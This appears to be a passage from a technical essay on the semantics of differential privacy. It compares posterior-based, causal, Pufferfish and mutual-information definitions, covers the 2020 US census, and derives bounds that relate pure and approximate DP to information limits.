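The argument needs only a small ε and a promise that covers every record and every prior. Kifer and Machanavajjhala published the result in 2011 under the name "no free lunch". Their later paper *Pufferfish* concludes that a privacy definition without assumptions about the data allows little more than publishing nothing.

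In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius set the goal that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) prove an impossibility result for this goal. They use a single, publicly known prior and vary what other information the adversary receives. Their argument has four premises.

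1. The release is useful. A user can learn from it the answers w to some questions about the data, and nobody could have predicted those answers.
2. The data almost always contain a secret y, some ℓ bits long, whose exposure would be a breach.
3. The release alone protects the secret. Without outside help, nobody who reads it can produce y except with some small probability.
4. The adversary may also have auxiliary information, which can depend on the data.

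Dwork and Naor measure unpredictability by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. If w has a min-entropy somewhat above 3ℓ bits, a standard procedure can extract from it a string r of ℓ bits that are almost uniformly random even given y. The auxiliary information is the recipe for extracting r, together with y ⊕ r, which is y with a bit flipped wherever r has a 1. This message is nearly random to someone without the release, as with a one-time pad, but a reader of the release knows w, computes r and recovers y. An error-tolerant version of the procedure recovers r even from noisy answers, and noise large enough to prevent this would also make the answers useless.

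Dwork and Naor give the example of a database of average heights by nationality, where a person's exact height is the secret. The adversary has heard that the broadcaster Terry Gross "is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman". The adversary learns relatively little from this remark alone, but can calculate her height once the averages are published. Dwork and Naor concede that the adversary in their proof is "arguably contrived", but it is enough to show that no useful mechanism can meet Dalenius's goal.

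Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe a less contrived case, a smoking study. A health insurer that does not know smoking harms the lungs reads a clinical study that establishes the link. The insurer knows that Alice smokes, so it raises her premium. The study was useful because the link was unknown. The secret is Alice's risk of disease, and the auxiliary information is that she smokes. The insurer's belief about Alice changes sharply whether or not she took part in the study.

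### Comparing two posteriors

Alice's participation made almost no difference to what the insurer concluded, and differential privacy can guarantee as much for every prior. Kasiviswanathan and Smith, who credit the idea to Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry, compare the adversary's posterior after the real release with the posterior after a release in which a fixed default value d replaced the person's record. Let b be the prior. The two posteriors are

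b₀(x | y) = b(x)·Pr[M(x) = y] / Σ b(z)·Pr[M(z) = y],

bᵢ(x | y) = b(x)·Pr[M(d, x₋ᵢ) = y] / Σ b(z)·Pr[M(d, z₋ᵢ) = y],

with both sums running over all datasets z. In the hypothetical case the adversary knows that the curator made the replacement.

If M is ε-DP, then for every prior, output, person and dataset with positive prior probability,

e^−2ε ≤ b₀(x | y) / bᵢ(x | y) ≤ e^2ε.

The datasets x and (d, x₋ᵢ) are neighbours or identical, so the numerators differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The same is true of each term in the denominators, and therefore of their sums. The two formulas therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε) in either direction. Correlations between records affect only b, which is the same in both formulas, so the proof needs no assumption about them.

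Kasiviswanathan and Smith state the result in total variation distance, and their constants do not quite match. The theorem gives a limit of e^ε − 1 for an ε-DP mechanism, but the version they prove assumes (ε/2)-DP. For an ε-DP mechanism their proof yields only e^2ε − 1. The smaller limit is nevertheless correct. Using the real record instead of the default multiplies the probability of any output by something between e^−ε and e^ε, depending on the dataset. The odds of any statement about the data therefore differ between the two posteriors by at most e^2ε. The formula for the largest possible change in a belief, with 2ε in place of ε, then limits the difference in probability to

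(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

At ε = 0.1 this is 5.0 percentage points, whereas e^ε − 1 is 10.5 and e^2ε − 1 is 22.1.

The factor of two in the exponent cannot be removed. Suppose the adversary knows that Alice's bit is 1 and that the other bits add up to either 10 or 20. The curator publishes the total with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and the output is 15. With Alice's bit included, the candidate totals are 11 and 21, at distances 4 and 6 from the output, so the adversary's odds in favour of 10 are multiplied by e^(2ε). If her bit is replaced by 0, the candidate totals are 10 and 20, both at distance 5 from the output, and the odds do not change.

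Conversely, suppose the two posteriors never differ by more than t < ½ on any statement. Give two neighbouring datasets a prior probability of ½ each. Replacing the record in which they differ with the default makes them identical, so the hypothetical posterior stays at ½. The real posterior is then at most ½ + t, so the likelihood ratio is at most (1 + 2t)/(1 − 2t). A mechanism that meets this bound is therefore differentially private, though converting ε to t and back roughly doubles a small ε.

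In the water example, an output of exactly 1 gives odds of e^100 in favour of contamination. If a 0 had replaced one household's bit, the odds would have been e^99.9. The adversary is practically certain of contamination in both cases, and no household could have prevented this by withholding its own record.

With δ > 0 the comparison can fail for some outputs. Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that if

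δ < (1 − e^−ε)² / n,

which is about ε²/n for small ε, then an (ε,δ)-DP mechanism keeps the two posteriors within e^3ε − 1 + 2√(nδ) of each other in total variation. This holds for all n people at once, with probability at least 1 − 4√(nδ). Merely meeting the condition does not buy much. With a million records and ε = 0.1, the theorem still allows a failure rate of 38% when δ is at its upper limit. Bringing it down to 1% takes a δ of about 6 × 10⁻¹².

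The probability in this theorem is also calculated over datasets drawn from the adversary's own prior. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give a counterexample, again due to Dwork and McSherry, in which this assumption fails. The adversary believes that a million bits are either all 0, or all 0 except for Alice's. In fact they are all 1, and the curator publishes the total with Gaussian noise. The output is close to a million, which is extremely unlikely under both beliefs but less so if Alice's bit is 1. With ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁸ and the noise variance they use, ln(1/δ)/ε², the odds on Alice's bit change by a factor of about e^540. They would not have changed if the curator had replaced her record with a 0. Kasiviswanathan and Smith attribute the change to the adversary's false beliefs and don't count it as a privacy violation. Pure DP doesn't require this exception, because its bound holds for every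 output.

### Inferences from other people's records

The new comparison does not count any inference that the adversary could have drawn without the person's own record. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a privacy harm. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) argues that an unwanted inference is a breach only if including the person's data caused it. Its example is a large cohort study of smoking and cancer that ended in 1972. The findings can raise the insurance premiums of a smoker born later, which is a real harm, but the study could not have breached that person's confidentiality because it never held their data.

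*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* makes the causal reading exact by distinguishing conditioning from intervening. Conditioning on Xᵢ = a means learning that the record is a, which also changes what one should believe about correlated records. Intervening means setting the record to a and leaving the others as they were, so the probabilities of the other records do not depend on a, even if the records are correlated. The proof for product priors used independence only to ensure this. A mechanism is ε-DP if and only if, for every record and every distribution of the data, changing the record from a to b by intervention changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. This equivalence has the same ε on both sides, unlike the comparison of posteriors.

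The intervention has to change a person's record, not the fact it describes. The paper's example is a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, who both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Changing Ada's entry affects the output through one record. Changing her genes could also change Byron's genes and so his entry, which means the effect on the output can be as large as 2ε. The paper connects this to McSherry's distinction between secrets about you and secrets from you. Differential privacy limits what the output reveals from a person's own record, but other people's records may contain much of the same information.

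This also explains why people who accept the same theorems have long disagreed about whether differential privacy assumes independent records or an informed adversary. Cuff and Yu call the informed adversary an implicit assumption of the definition. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* replies that the definition makes no assumption, and that one is needed only for a guarantee about association.

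The causal account is most persuasive when the inference rests on strangers' data, as it does for the smoker born after 1972. The water example is harder because no household's record made a difference on its own, yet if all 1,000 had stayed out, the adversary would have learned nothing. The exposed people's data did jointly cause the exposure. The same proof can compare the real release with one in which the curator replaced all k records of a group, and it keeps the posterior ratio within e^±2kε. This bound is useful for a group the size of a family but too loose to protect a town. Dwork and Naor accept this because the purpose of the release is to publish facts about large groups, though the mathematics does not determine how large a group must be before its secrets count as public facts.

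*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead that a release may reveal any feature of the data that someone who knew the true population distribution could already predict, but should protect features with high min-entropy. The insurer's conclusion is acceptable on this view because the distribution alone would have supported it. The disclosure of Terry Gross's height is also acceptable, provided that the published average is an accurate estimate from a large sample. The disclosure in the contaminated water example is not, because the distribution gives no clue to whether the common bit is 0 or 1.

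Their guarantee still compares posterior with prior. Pointwise maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output raises the probability of any dataset. If it never exceeds ε under the true distribution, no output can reveal a feature with min-entropy above ε (in nats) with certainty to an adversary who considers every dataset possible. Laplace noise never produces certainty, so the water release passes this test even with a posterior of 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Useful protection requires a leakage well below the entropy of the secret. A limit of 0.1, for example, would keep the posterior for a fair bit under 55.3%. The curator must also know the true distribution, or at least a class of distributions that contains it.

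### Definitions that name the priors

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework asks the curator to state such assumptions openly. An expert on the data specifies the potential secrets, the pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart, and a set of priors. A mechanism satisfies the definition if, for every listed pair s and s′, every prior θ in the set that gives both positive probability, and every output y,

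Pr[Y = y | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y = y | s′, θ],

and the same with s and s′ exchanged. As before, this limits the change in the odds between s and s′ to a factor of e^ε. The choice of pairs can be quite fine. A hospital could list "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" as a pair but leave out "Bob is ill" and "Bob is healthy". It could then reveal that Bob is ill, but not with which disease.

If the pairs are the possible values of each record and the set contains every product prior, the definition is equivalent to differential privacy. If the set contains every prior, the no-free-lunch argument applies. Useful choices lie between these extremes, and adding correlated priors usually reduces accuracy. To protect the households against the adversary who knows that their bits are equal, the curator would have to make means of 0 and 1 indistinguishable up to a factor of e^0.1. That takes Laplace noise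 of scale 10 on a number between 0 and 1, a thousand times as much as before. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) describes several such methods, which keep the Laplace mechanism and set its scale according to the correlation.

Specifying the priors can also reduce the noise needed. Nuradha and Goldfeld (2023), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, consider a company that wants to publish a department's average salary while hiding whether more than a certain number of its employees got a raise. A version of differential privacy would have to make every department above that number indistinguishable from every department at or below it. Pufferfish requires only that the two groups as a whole be indistinguishable under the assumed distributions, so the published average can be more accurate.

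They also list the framework's drawbacks. Few mechanisms exist for it, and the main general-purpose one requires a heavy computation over every pair of secrets. Its guarantees also don't compose in general. Suppose the secret is a bit S, and every prior in the set treats another bit R as fair and independent of S. Publishing either R or S ⊕ R alone reveals nothing about S, so each release satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but the two together reveal S.

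Yang and colleagues proposed Bayesian differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of an output can depend on one record, whether the adversary knows all, some or none of the other records. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* states the version for an adversary who knows none of them and requires it to hold for every distribution. The no-free-lunch argument rules out useful output under this requirement, so a curator who wants useful output has to restrict the distributions.

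Coupled-worlds privacy, which Bassily, Groce and colleagues introduced in 2013, combines a restricted set of priors with a comparison between two worlds. For each prior in the set, the real output must be close to something that a simulator could produce without the person's record. Kasiviswanathan and Smith had earlier proved a result of this kind for noise scaled to a function's local sensitivity, which is the most its value can change when one record of the actual dataset changes. Local sensitivity can be far smaller than the worst case over all datasets, so this approach can add much less noise. If an adversary's prior gives probability at least 1 − δ₁ to datasets with local sensitivity at most s, Laplace noise of scale s/ε keeps the real and hypothetical posteriors close with high probability, provided that δ₁ is far below 1/n. The guarantee therefore depends on a correct assumption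 about the adversary's prior, and does not cover an adversary who gives more probability to datasets with higher local sensitivity.

### The 2020 census

Kifer and colleagues, most of them at the US Census Bureau, use the comparison between posteriors to interpret the redistricting data that the Bureau published in August 2021. They reject comparisons with the prior because any general knowledge gained from the census would then count as a violation.

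Their example is Jessie, a 52-year-old Hispanic Asian woman. In the counterfactual world, the Bureau replaces her response with a fixed record chosen in advance, such as that of a 60-year-old White non-Hispanic man. Anything an attacker infers about Jessie in that world comes from other people's responses, for instance through what they show about the make-up of her community. If nearly all her neighbours share her ethnicity, the published tables may reveal it with high confidence in both the real and counterfactual worlds, and this would count as a statistical inference under the Bureau's standard. The standard protects information about how Jessie differs from the people around her.

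The example also shows why the mechanism has to be random. If the Bureau published an exact count of 52-year-old women, it would be 523 with Jessie's record and 522 without it. What an attacker could learn about her age from the count of 523 depends entirely on what the attacker already knows, and Kifer and colleagues see no prospect of agreement on what that is. If the Bureau adds noise, the same figure can occur with or without her record, and the Bureau can compare the probabilities of that figure in the two cases without modelling the attacker.

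Kifer and Machanavajjhala note that law or contract can oblige an agency to publish some figures exactly, as happens with some census products. An exact total makes records dependent even if they were independent before, because one person's value then constrains everyone else's. Later differentially private releases can leak too much if they don't account for this information. Kifer and Machanavajjhala propose Pufferfish partly as a way to include it in the priors.

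Even with the right comparison, a large ε gives a weak guarantee. If the redistricting data's equivalent ε of 17.14 were a pure guarantee, the theorem would allow Jessie's record to change an attacker's odds by a factor of up to e^34.28, or nearly 10¹⁵. Kifer and colleagues object to summarising the protection in one such number. They derive separate guarantees depending on what the attacker wants to learn about a person, and they extend the comparison of posteriors to zCDP.

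## Mutual information about one record

The limits so far apply to individual outputs, or to nearly all of them when δ > 0. Mutual information is an average over outputs, so a limit on it might still permit a rare output that reveals everything. Cuff and Yu nevertheless prove that one such limit lies between pure and approximate differential privacy in strength. They require

sup I(Xᵢ;Y | X₋ᵢ) ≤ μ nats,

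where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over every record i and every prior for the dataset. They call this condition mutual-information differential privacy. (They write the limit as ε. Here it is μ, to keep it apart from the ε of differential privacy.)

Conditioning on X₋ᵢ means assuming that the adversary already knows every record except the i-th. The conditional mutual information is an average over the values of those other records. But the limit μ applies to every prior, including priors that fix the other records at particular values, so it holds for each set of values separately. With the other records fixed, the i-th record is the input to a noisy channel and Y is the output. μ is then a limit on the channel's capacity, which is the most information it can carry under any prior on its input.

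The definition would be far too strong without the conditioning. The no-free-lunch argument would apply to a limit on I(Xᵢ;Y) that had to hold for every prior, because under some priors one record determines all the others. In the example of the thousand identical bits, the output gives almost ln 2 nats of information about each household's bit, but none once the other households' bits are known.

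If the records are independent, conditioning can only increase the information:

I(Xᵢ;Y) ≤ I(Xᵢ;Y | X₋ᵢ).

The limit therefore also applies to an adversary who has a product prior and knows none of the other records. A product prior can fix the values of those records, so limiting I(Xᵢ;Y) over all product priors gives an equivalent definition.

### Why one prior is not enough

*Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) calls the maximum over priors a major strength of the definition, because differential privacy does not depend on how the data are distributed. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) shows what can go wrong with a single fixed prior.

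In their counterexample, one value of the record is rare, with prior probability α. The mechanism outputs one of m symbols. For every common value, all m symbols are equally likely. For the rare value, the first symbol has probability β and the others share the rest equally. Mutual information weights each value by its probability, so it is at most α·ln m for any β, and it vanishes as α falls to zero. But seeing the first symbol multiplies the odds of the rare value against a common one by mβ. This factor falls to zero with β, so no finite ε bounds the change in odds for every β.

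The same problem arises when β is large. Suppose m is 1,000, α is one in a million, and the rare value always produces the first symbol. The mutual information is then below 0.000007 nats. Yet an investigator who has some reason to suspect Alice, and starts with a 50% belief that she has the rare value, will be 99.9% sure of it after seeing the first symbol. The fixed prior describes the population well but is far from this investigator's beliefs. The supremum over priors includes the investigator's prior, under which the same mechanism conveys nearly ln 2 nats.

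### From differential privacy to information

Let P and Q be the output distributions of an ε-DP mechanism on two neighbouring datasets, and let Z = p(Y)/q(Y), with Y drawn from Q. Then Z lies between e^−ε and e^ε, its mean is 1, and D(P‖Q) = E[Z ln Z]. The function z ln z is convex, so between two points its graph lies below the straight line that joins them. The expectation is therefore largest when Z takes only the extreme values e^−ε and e^ε. For the mean to be 1, the value e^ε must have probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which gives

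D(P‖Q) ≤ ε·e^ε/(1 + e^ε) − ε/(1 + e^ε) = ε·tanh(ε/2).

Cuff and Yu give a longer expression that simplifies to this one. The factor tanh(ε/2) equals (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), the largest advantage that ε-DP allows in membership inference. The bound is about ε²/2 for small ε and approaches ε for large ε. Randomised response attains the bound, which is 0.462 nats at ε = 1, so no smaller bound on the divergence holds for all ε-DP mechanisms.

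Convexity also carries the bound over to mutual information. Fix the other records, let P(a) be the prior probability that the i-th record is a, and let Mₐ be the output distribution in that case. The information is the average divergence from Mₐ to the mixture of all these distributions. Divergence is convex in its second argument, so

Σₐ P(a)·D(Mₐ ‖ Σ_b P(b)·M_b) ≤ Σₐ Σ_b P(a)·P(b)·D(Mₐ‖M_b) ≤ ε·tanh(ε/2).

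Every ε-DP mechanism therefore satisfies the information limit with μ = ε·tanh(ε/2), for every prior. (Alvim and colleagues had earlier published a formula for this direction, but it cannot be right as printed. For randomised response on a yes-or-no query at ε = 0.1, it gives an upper limit of about −0.07 nats, and information is never negative.)

The bound on mutual information is loose, although the bound on divergence is tight. At ε = 1, the divergence bound is 0.462 nats. For a fair bit, half the terms in the double sum are zero because they compare a distribution with itself, so the information bound is 0.231 nats. Randomised response conveys only 0.111 nats, because the mixture of the two output distributions is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

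A sharper limit comes from looking at the posterior directly. After any output, the ratios of posterior to prior for the possible values of the record lie within a factor of e^ε of one another, and their average under the prior is 1. The same convexity argument shows that the divergence from prior to posterior is largest when only two ratios occur. Maximising over the prior probability of the higher ratio gives

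I(Xᵢ;Y | X₋ᵢ) ≤ s − 1 − ln s, where s = ε/(1 − e^−ε).

This is 0.123 nats at ε = 1. *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation* (2016) gives the exact maximum for a record that is equally likely to take any of d values. The paper studies local differential privacy, in which people randomise their own records before sending them, but an adversary who knows every other record faces the same problem. The paper's formula gives 0.111 nats for d = 2 and approaches 0.123 as d grows.

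| ε | Limit on the divergence | Most information about a fair bit | Limit for any record and prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 0.502 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 7.99 | 0.690 | 4.92 |

For small ε, the sharper limit is about ε²/8, a quarter of the divergence bound. This agrees with *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014), which finds that the information is at most about ½·P(T)·P(Tᶜ)·ε² when ε is small enough. T is a set of values whose prior probability is as close to ½ as possible, and Tᶜ is its complement. At ε = 8, a mechanism can reveal almost all of a fair bit's 0.693 nats.

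### From information to differential privacy

For the return direction, suppose a mechanism satisfies the information limit μ. Take two neighbouring datasets with output distributions P and Q, and give each a prior probability of ½. The output then follows the mixture R = ½P + ½Q, and the information is ½D(P‖R) + ½D(Q‖R). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that D(P‖R) ≥ 2·TV(P,R)². Since R is halfway between P and Q, its distance from each is ½TV(P,Q). Therefore

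μ ≥ ½·TV(P,Q)², or TV(P,Q) ≤ √(2μ),

and the mechanism is (0,√(2μ))-DP.

Cuff and Yu also find the exact limit, δ = 1 − 2h⁻¹(ln 2 − μ), where h⁻¹ returns the probability below ½ that has the given binary entropy. It follows from their proof that, among channels with a given total variation distance between two outcomes, randomised response has the smallest capacity. At μ = 0.111 the exact limit is 0.462 and the simpler square-root formula gives 0.471, which is only slightly looser. Once μ reaches ln 2 the guarantee is empty, because the mechanism may publish one bit of the record exactly.

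A nonzero limit on mutual information never implies pure DP, even if the limit holds for every prior. In Alvim and colleagues' second example, a record has m possible values, and a mechanism outputs the true value with tiny probability β and otherwise outputs one of the others at random. At β = 0, every output rules out one value, so no finite ε holds. Yet the capacity is only ln(m/(m − 1)), or about 0.001 nats for m = 1,000. Alvim and colleagues suggest that ruling out a single value seems "quite harmless", and it usually is, but an adversary who has already narrowed the record down to two values learns the true one with probability 1/999.

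Cuff and Yu mention that a fuller conversion would give a curve of (ε,δ) pairs, but consider it too unwieldy to describe. Ngo, Östman and Graell i Amat (2024), in *On Local Mutual-Information Privacy*, work it out for a single record. They reduce the problem to two possible values and a yes-or-no output, and find the largest δ that a capacity of μ allows at each ε. As ε grows, this δ falls towards a positive floor p and stays above it. In nats, the floor satisfies

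h(p)/p = −ln(e^μ − 1),

and for small μ it is about 2.7μ. The mechanism at the floor raises a flag with probability p if the record has one particular value, and never otherwise. Anyone who sees the flag knows the record.

With μ = 0.01, such a flag can appear 2.7% of the time. To guarantee δ ≤ 10⁻⁶ from the information limit alone, μ would have to be below 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ nats. That would also rule out randomised response on a fair bit with any ε above 0.0017, although randomised response has δ = 0. Mutual information averages over both frequent small disclosures and rare total ones, so no choice of μ strictly limits the rare total disclosures while allowing a useful amount of the small ones.

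Particular mechanisms can do much better than the general conversion. Ngo and colleagues plot the δ of Gaussian noise with the same capacity, and this δ falls far below the floor as ε grows. They conclude that mutual information is too weak as a target for designing mechanisms but useful for analysing them. For example, they show that if the only constraint on a centred input is a mean square of at most s², Gaussian noise conveys the least information of all additive noise with variance σ². The capacity is then ½·ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats per coordinate.

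Ngo and colleagues also state a conversion for a fixed prior, meant to keep the output distribution for every value of the record close to the overall output distribution. This result is false. The proof treats a limit on the average over the record's values as a limit for each value. The rare value in Alvim and colleagues' first example is a counterexample, because its output distribution can be far from the overall one while the average divergence is nearly zero.

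### When approximate DP limits information

Cuff and Yu prove the other half of the equivalence, from (ε,δ)-DP to an information limit, only if a record has finitely many possible values or the mechanism has finitely many possible outputs. They first convert (ε,δ)-DP to a limit on total variation distance between neighbours,

δ′ = (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1),

which is again the limit on the membership advantage. If |𝒳| is the largest number of values that a record can take and |𝒴| is the number of possible outputs, then

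I(Xᵢ;Y | X₋ᵢ) ≤ 2h(δ′) + 2δ′·ln(min{|𝒴|, |𝒳| + 1}).

The proof expresses mutual information as a difference of two entropies. When there are finitely many possible outputs, it uses H(Y) − H(Y | Xᵢ), with the other records fixed. Each output distribution is within δ′ of the mixture of all of them, and two distributions this close on a finite set have similar entropies. When the record has finitely many possible values, the proof uses H(Xᵢ) − H(Xᵢ | Y) instead.

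The erasure channel shows why one of the two sets has to be finite. Suppose the dataset is a single record with N equally likely values. With probability δ the mechanism publishes the record, and otherwise it publishes a blank. Changing the record moves only a probability of δ, so the mechanism is (0,δ)-DP for every N. But the information is

I(X;Y) = δ·ln N,

which has no upper limit as N grows. If the record is a random one-megabyte file, ln N is about 5.5 million, so even with δ = 10⁻⁶ the output carries 5.5 nats on average. For a record with a continuous distribution the information is infinite. In all these cases the blank appears just as often and reveals just as little. Differential privacy limits the probability of the disclosure, while mutual information multiplies that probability by the size of the secret.

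Asoodeh, Aliakbarpour and Calmon (2021), in *Local Differential Privacy Is Equivalent to Contraction of E_γ-Divergence*, give a simpler limit in terms of the record's entropy:

I(X;Y) ≤ (1 − (1 − δ)e^−ε)·H(X).

At ε = 0 this limit is δ·H(X), which the erasure channel attains. The proof bounds the total variation distance between outputs, then applies a known theorem that mutual information shrinks by at least the same factor. The proof uses only one of the two inequalities in the definition of (ε,δ)-DP. Using both improves the factor to δ′ and the limit to δ′·H(X).

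These conversions are much weaker than the one for pure DP. For ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a record with 1,000 possible values, Cuff and Yu's formula gives an upper bound of 1.09 nats and the improved version of Asoodeh and colleagues' bound gives 0.35, whereas every 0.1-DP mechanism conveys at most 0.00125. Most of the difference comes from replacing ε with a total variation distance of 0.05, because the resulting bound must also cover a mechanism that publishes the whole record 5% of the time.

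Knowing δ at every ε, instead of at just one, removes the condition on the number of values. Let δ(t) be the smallest δ for which the mechanism is (t,δ)-DP. Ngo and colleagues prove that

I(Xᵢ;Y | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ∫₀^∞ (1 + e^−t)·δ(t) dt.

They obtain it by writing the Kullback–Leibler divergence as an integral of this kind and repeating the convexity step. For the erasure channel, δ(t) never falls, so the integral is infinite. For Gaussian noise on a single number, the integral equals ρ, the zCDP parameter. Any ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies the information limit with μ = ρ, because letting the order α fall to 1 in the definition of zCDP bounds the divergence between neighbours by ρ. A training run with a zCDP guarantee therefore has a limit on record-level information that does not depend on the size of the records or the model.

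### What the ordering means

Cuff and Yu summarise these results as an ordering. They call one definition stronger than another if, for any target parameters of the second, some positive parameters of the first guarantee them. In this sense, from strongest to weakest, the order is

ε-DP, then a limit on the divergence between neighbours, then a limit on information, then (ε,δ)-DP.

Each of the first two steps down leads to a strictly weaker guarantee, even for finite data. For example, an erasure channel can have very little capacity even though the divergence between neighbours is infinite. The last step leads to an equivalent guarantee when records or outputs come from a finite set.

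The equivalence concerns the limit where all the parameters go to zero together. There, (ε,δ)-DP is also equivalent to (0,δ)-DP, because small ε and δ imply a small total variation distance between the mechanism's output distributions on neighbouring datasets. In practice, however, someone might accept ε = 1 but require δ = 10⁻⁹. Converting that guarantee to total variation gives only a bound of 0.46, which no longer shows that δ was tiny. The theorem therefore does not justify reporting μ in place of (ε,δ).

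### Publishing one person at random

The mechanism that publishes a random person's record shows how much this matters. Kasiviswanathan and Smith consider a version that draws i uniformly from 1 to n and outputs both i and xᵢ. For any one person this is an erasure channel with δ = 1/n, so

I(Xᵢ;Y | X₋ᵢ) = (1/n)·H(Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ) ≤ (1/n)·ln|𝒳|.

With a million people and 1,000 possible values per record, the limit is 0.0000069 nats. The mechanism publishes somebody's full record every time it runs, yet by this measure it looks safer than randomised response at ε = 0.01, which conveys up to 0.0000125 nats about a fair bit. Kasiviswanathan and Smith use the mechanism to argue against defining privacy by mutual information under product priors, which is equivalent to Cuff and Yu's definition. They note that the mechanism also fails their comparison of posteriors for every ε and δ below 1.

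A much smaller μ would exclude this mechanism, but it would also make published statistics considerably less accurate. Suppose the million records are single bits and μ = 10⁻⁸. A curator who publishes a noisy count and relies on the general limit for ε-DP can use an ε of at most 0.00028. The Laplace noise then has a standard deviation of 5,000, ten times the sampling error of a count when half the population holds a 1. The same μ still allows a mechanism that publishes a random person's bit in 1.4% of runs and nothing in the others.

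Approximate DP avoids this trade-off by using a separate parameter, δ, for rare disclosures, provided that δ is far below 1/n, the value at which the random-record publisher satisfies the definition. *Privacy and Statistical Risk* (Barber and Duchi, 2014) describes the usual requirement that δ shrink faster than any power of 1/n as the dataset grows. Even a δ of 1/n² would limit the expected number of people exposed in this way to at most 1/n. No similar rule for μ can separate the two mechanisms, because the same amount of information can come from many slight changes of belief or from one complete disclosure.

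### Repeated releases and groups

Information limits add up under composition, as ε does. If a curator runs k mechanisms with independent noise on the same dataset, the chain rule splits the total information about record i into k terms:

I(Xᵢ;Y₁,…,Y_k | X₋ᵢ) = Σⱼ I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ | X₋ᵢ, Y₁,…,Yⱼ₋₁) ≤ Σⱼ I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ | X₋ᵢ).

The inequality holds because each output depends only on the dataset and its own noise, so earlier outputs can only reduce the information that a later one adds. If the mechanisms instead use separate groups of records, each person appears in only one group, so the limit stays at μ for any number of groups.

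Adding up the information limits for each release can give a much tighter limit than adding up ε first. After 100 releases at ε = 0.1, the total ε is 10, and the general limit at ε = 10 is 6.7 nats. But each release conveys at most 0.00125 nats, so together they convey at most 0.125 nats. The return theorem then limits the total variation distance to 0.5, so an adversary choosing between two equally likely values is right at most 75% of the time, compared with 99.995% under the pure guarantee at ε = 10.

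The noise has to be independent. In Cuff and Yu's counterexample, which works like the one for Pufferfish, one mechanism publishes X₁ ⊕ U, where U is a random key, and the next publishes U. Later mechanisms may still depend on earlier outputs if each meets its limit given everything already released.

Group privacy does not carry over in the same way. Cuff and Yu's counterexample has two records, X₁ and X₂. With probability 1 − q the mechanism publishes a blank. Otherwise it publishes the records' common value if they are equal, or a note that they differ if not. An adversary who knows X₂ can learn only whether X₁ equals it, so the information about either record given the other is at most q·ln 2. Another adversary might know that the records are equal but not what they contain, as with the genomes of identical twins. This adversary learns the whole value with probability q. If there are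 N equally likely values, the information about the pair is q·ln N, and if the value is continuous, the information is infinite.

For q = 0.01 and a million possible values, the limit for one record is 0.007 nats, but 0.138 nats can leak about the pair, about 20 times as much. The total variation distance, however, stays within q for any two datasets, and in general changing k records can increase it by at most a factor of k.

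With finitely many values, Cuff and Yu recover a limit for groups by going through total variation. If a mechanism meets the information limit μ for single records, then for any k of them, given all the others, the information is at most

2h(k√(2μ)) + 2k√(2μ)·ln M,

where M is the smaller of |𝒴| and |𝒳|^k + 1. The square root makes this weak. At μ = 0.00125, two records with a million values each already have a limit of 6.2 nats, if the number of outputs does not reduce M. Cuff and Yu suggest that the failure of group privacy may be a fortunate one, because a guarantee that extends to large groups also restricts how much anyone can learn from the dataset as a whole.

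## Mutual information about the whole dataset

Record-level limits do not simply add up to a limit on I(X;Y), the information the output carries about the whole dataset. In the water example, the conditional information about every household was zero, yet the output revealed the bit they all shared. The limit on I(X;Y) depends on the version of differential privacy and on whether the records are independent. The table gives upper bounds for 1,000 records with ε = 0.1, ρ = ½ε² = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

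| Guarantee | Any prior | Independent records |
|---|---|---|
| ε-DP | nε = 100 nats | ½ε²n = 5 nats |
| ρ-zCDP | ρn² = 5,000 nats | ρn = 5 nats |
| (ε,δ)-DP | none beyond the entropy of the data | ⅛ε²n + δn·ln 2 = 1.26 nats if each record is a fair bit, but no bound for records of unlimited size |

### Pure differential privacy

Any two datasets of n records differ in at most n of them. By group privacy, the probabilities of any output under the two datasets differ by a factor of at most e^(nε), so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions is at most nε. The convexity argument for a single record works for whole datasets too. The mutual information is at most the average divergence between the output distributions of two datasets drawn independently from the prior. Therefore

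I(X;Y) ≤ nε nats for every prior.

Earlier proofs gave weaker constants. *The limits of two-party differential privacy* (McGregor, Mironov and colleagues, 2010) studied two parties who each hold private data and exchange messages. It showed that the "information content" of the exchange, a symmetric quantity related to mutual information, is at most of order εn. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (De, 2011) held one party's data constant, which turns information content into ordinary mutual information, and obtained a bound of 3εn. De measures information in bits but also defines ε with powers of 2, so the unit conversions cancel and the bound is 3εn nats for ε as defined here.

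De also uses add/remove neighbours, under which two datasets of n records can be 2n steps apart. The bound of nε still holds, because mutual information never exceeds the average divergence from the mechanism's output distributions to any one fixed distribution. That fixed distribution can be the mechanism's output distribution on the empty dataset, which is at most n removals away from any other dataset.

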